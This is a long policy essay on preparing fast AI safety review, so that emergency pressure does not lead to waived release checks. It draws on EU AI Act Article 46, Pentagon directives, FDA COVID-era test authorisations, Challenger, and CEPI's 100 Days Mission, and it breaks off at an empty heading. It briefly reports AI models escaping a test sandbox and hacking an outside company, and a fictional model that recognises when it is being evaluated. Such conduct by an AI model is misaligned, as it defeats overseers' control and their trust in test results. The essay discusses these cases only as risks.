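# Preparing fast AI safety review before an emergency, so that release checks need not be waived

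## Release gates, waivers and expedited review

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests the model for dangers, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon or break into other people's computers, or whether it takes actions that nobody asked for. Outside reviewers, some of them from government institutes, also test certain models. Few people outside the company usually mind the time this takes. But in an emergency, if a model could help against an epidemic or an attack, those who want it may argue that the tests take too long and ask the company or the government to skip them.

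One way to avoid waiving release checks in an emergency is to write the tests, hire the reviewers and rehearse the decision beforehand, so that a real review fits into the time available. Public health has tried something similar with the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Whether the idea would work for AI depends on several claims that are easy to confuse. Phrases like "fast track" and "emergency authorisation" add to the confusion because they can mean either a quick check or no check at all.

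### The terms, with a power grid as the example

Suppose attackers have broken into the control systems of a national power grid. Substations are going offline, and engineers expect a whole region to lose power within the week. An AI company has just finished training a model that is unusually good at finding and fixing flaws in control software. The grid operator wants the model today, but the company has not yet tested it for release, and the full set of tests would take six weeks.

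There are good reasons to test the model first. Attackers who get hold of it could use it to find flaws to exploit, just as defenders use it to find flaws to fix. A repair that works at most substations might trip the breakers at the rest. A model with direct access to the grid's controls may also act outside its assigned task. The emergency makes none of these problems less likely, and each would do more damage because the grid has no spare capacity left. The decision is hard because the emergency also makes delay more harmful.

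A *release gate* is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer releases it or before someone puts it to a new use. For example, a model already on sale for writing office software must pass a gate again before the operator connects it to substations. If the company would go ahead whatever the result, the test is only a measurement, not a gate.

A *waiver* is a decision to let a model through a release gate without the check. For example, the energy minister signs a letter and the operator installs the model that afternoon. The letter may impose conditions, such as keeping full logs or having an engineer approve each repair. These conditions may be sensible, but the minister has chosen them without any test results.

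*Expedited review* is the same check, or a stated core of it, done in less time by reviewers who can still refuse release. Without the power to refuse, the review would amount to a waiver. From the six weeks of tests, the reviewers might pick those that bear on the grid, which check whether the model damages a simulated substation, whether an outsider can talk it into helping the attack, and whether it stays within the systems it has permission to touch. Working in shifts, they finish in four days. They state which tests they left out, so that the minister knows what the result does not cover.

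*Provisional release* means release to limited users for a limited time while review continues. For example, forty of the operator's engineers could use the model for two weeks on the operator's own machines while the reviewers run the remaining tests. Provisional release can follow an expedited review or no review at all. With no prior review, it is a small waiver with an end date. Fewer people can misuse the model, but on the first day the reviewers know as little about it as they would under the minister's letter. The end date may also be hard to enforce, because taking a tool away from engineers who have come to depend on it is probably harder than refusing it at the start.

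*Review capacity* is the people, tests, computing power, access and authority needed to finish a review by a given date. For the grid, this means reviewers who understand both AI models and control equipment, a simulated substation, processors to run the tests, the company's permission to examine the model closely, and an official with the authority to refuse approval. Capacity depends on the deadline, so even a very good team that needs six weeks has no capacity for a review due this Friday. Having more of one component also doesn't make up for lacking another. If everything else is in place but the company's lawyers need ten days to agree on access, the review takes at least ten days.

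### Two kinds of emergency

In the grid example, the crisis is a human one, and people want a model because it might help. Much writing on AI emergencies is instead about crises that an AI system causes or makes worse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into an outside company. In an event like that, responders are under pressure to isolate the system, shut it down and find out what it did, not to approve a release.

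An emergency caused by AI and an emergency that calls for a new AI model can happen at the same time. If the attackers on the grid are using AI agents, the defenders may want a stronger model to counter them, and one ministry could be trying to shut down one system while under pressure to approve another. A government that releases an untested model to end one crisis may also start a new one. Some preparation helps in both cases, such as having reviewers who already know the models and have access to them. But a plan for shutting down a model does not help anyone approve one quickly, which is what the grid's defenders want.

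### How existing law words the choice

The EU's AI Act contains an emergency exception that combines several of the options above. Article 43 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (one meant for a use that the Act lists as risky, such as running critical infrastructure) to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale) may authorise a specific system before the assessment is complete. The authority needs a justified request and an exceptional reason, which can be public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The grid would qualify as such an asset. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment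 continues, so this part of the exception is a form of provisional release.

Under paragraph 3, the authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The unfinished assessment is meant to establish that compliance, so the authority has to reach its conclusion early, and Article 46 does not specify how. An authority with its own testers and a simulated substation could in effect carry out an expedited review, but one without them would have to rely almost entirely on the provider's word.

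In the most urgent cases, paragraph 2 lets police and civil protection authorities put a system into service first and request the authorisation during or after use, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority then refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard all its results and outputs. Discarding outputs is practical for a list of suspects or a damage forecast, but less practical for a repair already running in three hundred substations. Until the authority decides, the system is in effect operating under a waiver. Other member states and the European Commission have 15 calendar days to object to an authorisation, and if a dispute follows, the Commission decides whether the authorisation stands.

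Under Article 43(2), providers of systems for critical infrastructure, and for most of the other listed uses, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. For a grid system, the Article 46 exception therefore mostly removes the wait for the provider's own checks. The lawmakers' reason for the exception, given on the European Commission's *Recital 130* page, is that "rapid availability of innovative technologies may be crucial" for health, safety and the environment.

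The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the 2024 wording of Article 46 unchanged but postponed the requirements it depends on. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, so for the moment there is little for a provider to be excused from. Article 43 is about high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model comes under it only once someone builds it into such a system. The Act's scope clause, as archived by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that gave the defence of its grid to the army might never need Article 46.

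American military policy has a plainer waiver. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A substantially changed version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", as the trade news site Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The 2012 version had the same clause. The quoted condition is that the need is urgent, regardless of how long the review would take.

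It is unclear how often the clause has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a defence official, asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had since gone through the review, said he could not comment on individual systems.

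The directive would not cover the grid model, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, but it shows another way to handle urgency. Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage incoming materiel to defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attack need no senior review and go through ordinary approval channels. The department decided this in advance for the whole class of uses, so nobody has to request a waiver during an attack.

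EU law on crisis goods comes closer to prepared review. Directive (EU) 2024/2749 and Regulation (EU) 2024/2748 add emergency procedures to the rules for a range of manufactured products. Like Article 46, they provide for derogation, meaning a permitted departure from the normal assessment. They also provide for priority assessment, under which the bodies that check products deal with crisis goods first, whereas Article 46 has only a general duty to complete the assessment without undue delay. Priority assessment reduces the wait before testing but doesn't make the test itself faster, and it doesn't help if a body has nobody able to test the product in question, such as protective masks.

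### The case for preparing

Several groups have called for governments to prepare for AI emergencies, mostly ones caused by AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines such preparedness as efforts to predict, detect or prevent time-sensitive emergencies related to AI. It examines three scenarios for the US government: a system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include a dedicated preparedness unit, auditors placed inside AI companies like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, written plans with triggers for activating them, and regular drills.

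In their fictional loss-of-control scenario, a company tests its model and finds dangerous capabilities. The tests also show that the model can tell when someone is evaluating it, which makes the company's scientists doubt later results. The company uses the model internally anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will build something similar and overtake it, so the failure does not come from a lack of time to test.

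AI experts from several countries, among them Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, put their names to a statement in September 2024 that asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite the statement as part of a growing consensus that China should prepare for emergencies caused by AI. They define an emergency as a catastrophe on the scale of a major natural disaster, and they compare their focus more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to which tests they will run, which results would count as dangerous, and what they will do at each threshold. Developers who do this will have less to argue about when the results come in.

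*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks the US government to build the capacity to understand what new models can do, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. It recommends contingency plans that would allow "expedited policy action" and regular tabletop exercises with companies. It also recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, the government's centre for evaluating AI, and preparing a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fall short. CNAS wants to expedite policy rather than model review, but an evaluation centre with money and staff is a large part of what a fast review of the grid model would need.

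Prepared review would use these tools (resident experts, plans and drills) in a human emergency, when people want a model released. The argument for it is that a government or company that prepares well enough will no longer have to waive a gate for lack of time. This argument depends on all four of its premises.

1. Decision-makers waive release gates largely because review is slow. The minister signs the letter because six weeks is too long, and would have chosen a four-day review had anyone been able to offer one. Other motives, such as rivalry with another country or a low opinion of the tests, play a smaller part.

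2. Work done beforehand can remove much of the delay. The simulated substation, the access agreement and the reviewers' security clearances do not depend on which model arrives or who attacks the grid, so they can be in place before either is known.

3. The faster review still finds what matters. Four days of chosen tests catch the defects that would have led the reviewers to refuse the model after six weeks, or at any rate those that could do serious harm on the grid.

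4. Decision-makers will then use the faster review and accept a refusal. If the reviewers say no on the fourth day, with the region about to lose power, the minister does not send the letter anyway.

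## Whether gates are waived because review is slow

In the grid example, the minister signs the letter because six weeks is too long. Real decision-makers may have that reason or different ones, and preparation helps only when the reason is delay. A small calculation shows how much speed alone can change the choice.

### What a waiver saves and what it costs

Suppose the minister weighs two things. Each day of review costs c, the damage that the model would have prevented that day, so a review of T days costs c × T. On the other side is the chance of catching a bad model. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious defect, q the chance that the review finds it, and L the loss that the minister avoids by finding it. On average the review is then worth p × q × L, and the minister does better to waive it when

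c × T > p × q × L

L is the harm a defective model would have done minus any good it would have done, because a minister who refuses the model prevents both.

A faster review can be worth running even if it finds fewer defects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each day of delay costs $50 million, the model has a 2% chance of a serious defect, and finding the defect avoids a $50 billion loss. A 30-day review that finds 60% of such defects costs $1.5 billion in delay and saves $600 million on average, so waiving it is cheaper. A 7-day review that finds only 40% of them costs $350 million and saves $400 million on average, so running it is cheaper.

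Rearranging the formula shows that a review beats a waiver if q/T is greater than c/(p × L), which is 0.05 with these numbers. The review therefore has to provide more than five percentage points of detection for each day it takes. The 30-day review provides two points a day and the 7-day review nearly six. Preparation helps if it shortens the review by a larger proportion than it lowers the detection rate. Whether real tests behave that way is still an empirical question, because the 40% detection rate used here is invented.

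The margin is small, though. If the minister thinks the chance of a defect is 1.5% instead of 2%, the 7-day review saves only $300 million and waiving it is again the better choice. Nobody has a good figure for p before testing a model, and the estimate will often come from the company that built the model or the agency that wants it. Two officials who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions because their estimates differ by half a percentage point, which neither can measure.

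The formula also leaves out what it costs the minister to hear "no". A refusal may embarrass a government that has promised the model to the public, or hand a contract to a rival. Once the refusal is on file, the minister also has to take the blame for overriding it. Call this cost N. The minister pays it whenever the review finds a defect, so waiving now wins when

c × T > p × q × (L − N)

With N at $10 billion, the 7-day review is worth $320 million to the minister, less than the $350 million it costs. Cutting it to 6 days would make it worth running, if it still found 40% of defects. But if N is larger than L, no review is short enough to be worth running, even one that takes an afternoon. This is plausible because the minister bears N personally, while the public bears most of L. In that case, a better test makes a waiver more attractive, because it is more likely to produce the result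 the minister doesn't want.

Premise 1 is in effect the claim that c × T drives most waivers and that N is small.

### COVID-19 tests in 2020

The best evidence for the premise comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks medical tests before manufacturers may sell them. It normally requires reasonable assurance that a test is safe and effective. On 4 February 2020 the US health secretary declared an emergency, which let the FDA authorise a coronavirus test if it reasonably believed that the test "may be effective". Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020) describes this lower standard. Shuren ran the FDA's device centre and Stenzel its diagnostics office, so they were writing about their own decisions. The procedure, called emergency use authorisation, is close to an expedited review because the FDA asks for less evidence but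 can still refuse.

Even this faster check became a bottleneck. The FDA usually lets hospital and university laboratories make tests for their own use without authorisation, but in the emergency it required them to apply. *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, a post by industry lawyers on FDA Law Blog, traces the early shortage of tests directly to this policy. The lawyers act for companies that the FDA regulates, and their account is too simple, because the first test to be authorised was itself faulty. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, received that authorisation on 4 February. *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that progress was slowed for weeks by problems such as contamination in samples meant to contain no virus. An instant review would not have repaired the CDC's test, although it might have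 let other laboratories fill the gap sooner.

Applications then arrived faster than the FDA could read them. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers January to May 2020. The watchdog looked at 237 developers who had sought authorisation in that period, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020*. It found a record number of submissions, many of them poor and from developers who did not know the agency's process, so T depended on the applicants as well as the reviewers. The FDA responded by letting certified high-complexity laboratories validate their own tests, which *SARS-CoV-2 and Variant Diagnostic Testing Approaches in the United States* attributes to the overwhelming demand for reviews. Shuren and Stenzel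 report that the agency had authorised 163 diagnostic tests by the end of July.

Antibody tests got a fuller waiver, and many of them worked badly. They look for signs of past infection and are of little use for finding out who is infectious now. On 16 March 2020 the FDA allowed manufacturers to sell them without authorisation while its staff concentrated on the large number of tests for active infection, the trade site Medical Device Network reports. Within two weeks 37 commercial manufacturers had told the agency they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April the number was 164, according to Fierce Biotech, another trade site.

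On 4 May, seven weeks after waiving review of antibody tests, the FDA required it again. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by two senior FDA officials, Shah and Shuren, presented the change as part of a continual balancing of risks and benefits. *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020), from the law firm Mintz, noted that they also defended the March policy because early antibody tests had helped to show how far the virus had spread. Instead of simply restoring the old process, the agency recommended performance thresholds for the tests and offered a streamlined application, CNBC reported, so manufacturers knew in advance what performance was expected and reviewers had less to read.

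Shuren and Stenzel were blunter in a second article in February 2021. They called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, "we would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed without FDA review", as quoted in the trade magazine MD+DI. By then the FDA had withdrawn 225 tests that fell short of its standards, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list, according to Quartz.

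The antibody case fits premise 1 well. The FDA had too few reviewers for two kinds of test, so it kept them on the more urgent kind and waived the check on the other. It had no particular reason to fear a bad result, since refusing any one of 164 manufacturers would have done it little harm. When it saw what it had let through under the waiver, it brought the check back in a faster form.

There were other motives too. Government officials had been promoting antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, which Shuren and Stenzel say helped to flood the market, according to MedTech Dive. The same site reports that the Inspector General found the FDA had made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Mintz adds that many people saw the March policy as an overcorrection, after heavy criticism of the government's earlier handling of testing.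 A regulator that has just been blamed for delay is eager to avoid more of it. Faster review would still have eased that pressure by reducing the delay for which the FDA could be blamed.

According to CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021), both officials wrote that agencies need to get ready before a pandemic, and they proposed a mechanism for evaluating tests faster next time. The United States later built such a mechanism for home tests.

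### Testing as a "blocker" at the Pentagon

The clearest recent case of a government waiving checks on AI for the sake of speed involves no particular emergency. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the Department of Defense's second name. It directs the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law.

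The memorandum leaves unclear whether the department should remove obstacles to testing or testing itself. It says that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, permission to operate software, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, "blockers to" testing could mean whatever delays it, which prepared review would also remove. But the phrase "other policies that inhibit" counts testing among the policies that slow experimentation and fielding. Hegseth's speech at the launch is ambiguous in the same way. He said that barriers to data sharing, test and evaluation and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", as quoted in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

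The memorandum has its own version of the waiver inequality, which asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment here means roughly how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend). This settles the comparison for every model before anyone knows how long a review would take or what it might find. The older waiver for autonomous weapons is at least limited to urgent cases.

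Still, 30 days is a deadline, and a department that could review a model in 20 days would meet it without waiving any checks. If slow testing were the main problem, one would expect the strategy to fund faster testing. It does direct money to computing power, data access and AI talent, and one of its seven lead projects is about simulation, which testers could use. But the unclassified text includes no instruction to hire more testers or give them a timetable. It calls for monthly figures on how quickly projects deploy AI, but not for a count of the checks that the board waives.

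The White House took a more mixed position in June. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for national security staff to get frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, "without delay". But it requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for this work. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and a revised autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. A standard test method and a test range both reduce T without giving up the check, so this memorandum is closer to prepared review than Hegseth's.

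Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for this assurance work and directs no funding to it. They also write that it orders the deployment of new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy, not the presidential memorandum. They are more convincing when they argue that the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers but built too little in their place. On 1 May, for example, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people and facilities to evaluate their models.

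Waiving checks also seems to have saved less time than one might expect. The January strategy called for first demonstrations of its lead projects within six months, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the date. They do not say why, so this is weak evidence, but testing was probably not the only cause of delay. They also argue that soldiers will learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. If so, delivering the model sooner does not mean soldiers will use it sooner, and the waiver saves less than the expected c × T.

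*Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division. Officials said the division was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

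Seven salaries cost very little compared with delaying a weapon. If the department had minded only the delay, it would presumably have filled the posts, since the division's work was supposed to make adoption faster. The vacancies suggest that the leadership put a low value on what the reviewers would find. But the reorganisation could explain them just as well, or the office may have neglected hiring without anyone deciding to.

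The people building the systems think there are risks to find. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close.

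In December 2025 the GAO also told the Pentagon how to test faster without testing less. It compared the department's rules for weapons with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds and use digital copies of the product. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the department agreed with seven of the GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. This suggests that at least part of the Pentagon would rather speed up testing than skip it.

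### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

At about the same time, the White House was negotiating with the AI industry over how long the government should have to examine a new model. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before their developers released them to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR, the source of this account, finds that little else of substance changed.

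The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, Executive Order 14409), covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which could well include a model that finds and fixes flaws in a grid's control software. The order also aims to get such models to operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities, where appropriate. A grid operator chosen as a trusted partner might therefore wait up to 30 days while government experts tested the model.

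The government cannot refuse a release, so that wait is not a release gate. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. A developer in a hurry can therefore decline to take part without a waiver. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, lists that possibility among the order's likely gaps in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), along with a review period too short to find the risks.

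The haggling partly supports premise 1. Developers clearly care how long a review takes, and cutting it by two thirds was enough to get the order signed. But BGR gives three lengths without estimating how long a good test of hacking ability takes, so the 30 days may be a political compromise with no basis in what testers need. A managing director at the firm also writes that the industry still generally feared, after the cut, that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Developers with that fear worry that someone may one day be able to block a release, and a 14-day window would worry them almost as much as a 90-day one.

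The voluntary framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), which adds that talks on next steps were under way. The benchmarks are classified and the order does not publicly define the models it covers, so outsiders know little about how the framework works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes having research centres already under government contract check the assessments. This would add some time, but the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

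### When the answer was already known

The space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case against the premise. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through one of these seals and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally blocked further flights until the problem was resolved. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's final flight. The shuttle broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. That June, the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reported that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

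A faster test would not have helped, because the engineers had already found the defect. Fixing it meant redesigning the joint, and the shuttle did not fly again for 32 months after the accident. In the formula's terms, T was close to zero, the detection that q represents had already happened, and N was very large.

The review on the night before the launch was even closer to an expedited one. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were worried about the cold. Within a few hours, in time for a conference call that evening, they reached the right answer and advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius). NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's own managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

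The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less damning account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely. On her reading, each safe flight lowered their estimate of p until the constraint seemed like a formality, so they need not have been avoiding bad news. But faster review would not have corrected a false sense of safety, just as it would not have removed the fear of a refusal.

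A report about OpenAI from April 2025 is harder to classify. Citing eight people familiar with the testing, Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* wrote that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, where it had once allowed months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Her sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. METR, an outside group that evaluated OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, also said it had done the work in a relatively short time.

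OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI was making the argument for prepared review, though Criddle's sources had accused it of cutting corners. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who knows only that testing fell from months to days can't tell whether the company tested more efficiently or tested less.

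Competition weakens the premise in another way. In a race between companies, the deadline comes from rivals, rather than from an epidemic or a failing grid as in a human emergency. If those rivals also learn to test in a week, companies will be under pressure to test in three days. A few days after Criddle's article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Under the new version, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though only after confirming that the overall danger had changed and saying so publicly. A rival's release can trigger that clause however fast OpenAI's own review is.

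### Telling slow review from unwelcome review

These cases suggest testing whether officials still grant waivers when a credible review, with power to refuse, could finish before the deadline. If waivers mostly stop once prepared review cuts T below the time available, slowness was the reason for them. If officials keep granting them at much the same rate, they had another reason.

Collecting that evidence would take little work. For each waiver, an official would record how many days the emergency allowed, how many days a review needed and whether anyone had already seen a bad result. NSPM-11 has a similar rule for agencies that keep a contract with a company that repeatedly breaches NSPM-11's policies. The exception may last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. Hegseth's memorandum has no such rule for the requirements that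 the Barrier Removal Board waives.

A second sign of whether a check was waived for lack of time is whether testing continues afterward. An official who was only short of time has no reason to stop the tests and can promise in advance to act on the result. The FDA did roughly this with antibody tests, and the EU's emergency exception requires it when a system enters service while the assessment continues. An official who cancels the remaining tests, or won't say what result would end the release, is probably avoiding what the tests might show.

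Neither sign is conclusive. A minister might turn down a four-day review because four days of testing seem too few to learn anything, in which case the minister objects to q and not to the delay. One could check by asking whether the minister would act on the full six-week result if it were already available. Mulloy had the equivalent of that result for seven launches, and they went ahead.

On this evidence, premise 1, that gates are waived because review is slow, is true of only some waivers. It holds for the antibody tests, where officials had more tests than their reviewers could handle and restored the check once they saw the damage. It doesn't hold for Challenger. The Pentagon's strategy complains of slow review, but its neglect of reviewers is consistent with the department not much wanting their findings. Without a record of individual waivers, nobody can tell which reason is the real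 one.

Preparing fast review might do some good even where slow review isn't the reason gates are waived. A minister who can say "there was no time" doesn't have to give any other reason. If reviewers can finish by Friday, a minister who signs the waiver on Tuesday has to say that the grid can't wait three days, that the tests are worthless, or that the results would make no difference. The public can argue with any of these.

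## The 100 Days Mission and what it moves ahead of the emergency

The most detailed plan for removing delay by working beforehand, as premise 2 requires, comes from vaccine development. In March 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccines, announced a goal of being able to develop one in under 100 days, according to McKinsey's *Accelerating pandemic response efforts*. The United Kingdom, which held the G7 presidency that year, launched the goal with CEPI as the 100 Days Mission, and the G20's leaders later endorsed it. The full target, according to Victor Dzau's *100 Days Mission* (2025), is for the world to be able to produce safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines at scale within 100 days of identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic.

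For vaccines, day 100 is the day of a first authorisation, and most people would wait longer for a dose. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), whose mandate ends in March 2027, tracks progress on all three products in a yearly report and a scorecard.

### Where the 326 days went

CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) reconstructs how long ten COVID-19 vaccines took to be authorised. CEPI worked with McKinsey and interviewed 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers. It counted the days from 11 January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, until a strict national regulator or the World Health Organization (WHO) first authorised each vaccine. The times ranged from 326 days for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine to 706 days for the slowest.

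By CEPI's dates, Pfizer and BioNTech took 103 days to design candidate vaccines, test them in the laboratory and give the first volunteer a dose, by which time the mission's 100 days would have run out. They spent the next 95 days on early human trials, which settled the choice of candidate and the dose. The last 128 days went on the final (Phase III) trial, which tests in tens of thousands of people whether the vaccine prevents disease, and on the regulator's review.

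This was fast by earlier standards. A Phase III trial usually takes between 26 and 48 months, but those for the first COVID-19 vaccines took about four months. Filing and review had typically taken a year, but took less than a month for these vaccines, partly because regulators used rolling review, reading the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

Much of the time saved had previously been spent waiting. CEPI estimates that vaccine development traditionally included about 12 months of "white space", such as handovers between departments and gaps between committee meetings. In 2020 developers cut this to less than three weeks by removing layers of management and letting expert teams make decisions on incomplete data. Pfizer also automated the cleaning of its trial data and had the final dataset ready 22 hours after the last cases came in, instead of the usual three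 to six weeks.

Developers also drew on work they had done for other reasons. Moderna made its first batches 42 days after the sequence came out, using data from its research on Zika and on MERS, a related coronavirus. In 2016, the US government had promised up to $125 million for the Zika work. BioNTech produced its first experimental batches within a week on equipment it had set up for cancer treatments. Pfizer recruited more than 44,000 volunteers at 153 sites with help from ICON, a clinical trial company it had partnered with since 2011.

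### What the plan changes

CEPI thinks that if every developer had matched the best practice of 2020 at every step, a vaccine would have taken 250 to 300 days. Getting to 100 days requires a different procedure. The table compares CEPI's estimates for each step.

| Step | COVID-19 vaccines | Best practice at every step | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory work, first batches | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 30 days |
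| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | replaced by data from related vaccines |
| Final trial | 16 weeks | 15 weeks | about 60 days |
| Filing and review | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | about 10 days |

CEPI would also shorten the gap before the final trial by two to four weeks. The best-practice savings total 9 to 18 weeks, only two of which come from filing and review. The 100-day plan is 226 days faster than Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, and CEPI attributes about a month of that, roughly an eighth, to better-prepared regulators. The rest comes from development, manufacture and trials.

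Most of the advance work doesn't depend on which virus arrives. Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in people. For each of the most dangerous families, researchers would develop and test a prototype vaccine against one member that they could adapt when a relative appeared. They would build the prototypes on platforms, which are production methods such as mRNA that stay largely the same from one vaccine to the next. Regulators could approve a "masterfile" of safety data on the unchanging parts of a platform, so developers would not have to resubmit those data in an emergency.

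Trial sites on every continent would already have trained staff and standard protocols, and countries would keep registers of willing volunteers. Factories would stay "warm", meaning staffed and ready to switch products within days or weeks. Regulators would agree in advance which trial designs and results they would accept for a disease of a given severity. The equivalent in AI review would be setting the pass marks before anyone knows which model will be tested.

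Other steps would still happen during the outbreak, but in parallel. Developers would run animal safety studies alongside the first human trials and start large-scale manufacture before knowing whether the vaccine works. CEPI expects early manufacture to save about two months, though the batches would be wasted if the vaccine fails.

CEPI compares this preparation to a Formula 1 pit stop, which teams have cut from well over a minute to less than two seconds. To do that, they had to redesign the cars and the tools as well as practice. By the same logic, a prepared review team could speed up its work only to a limited extent if the AI model's developer had made no provision for outside testing.

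### What cannot shrink

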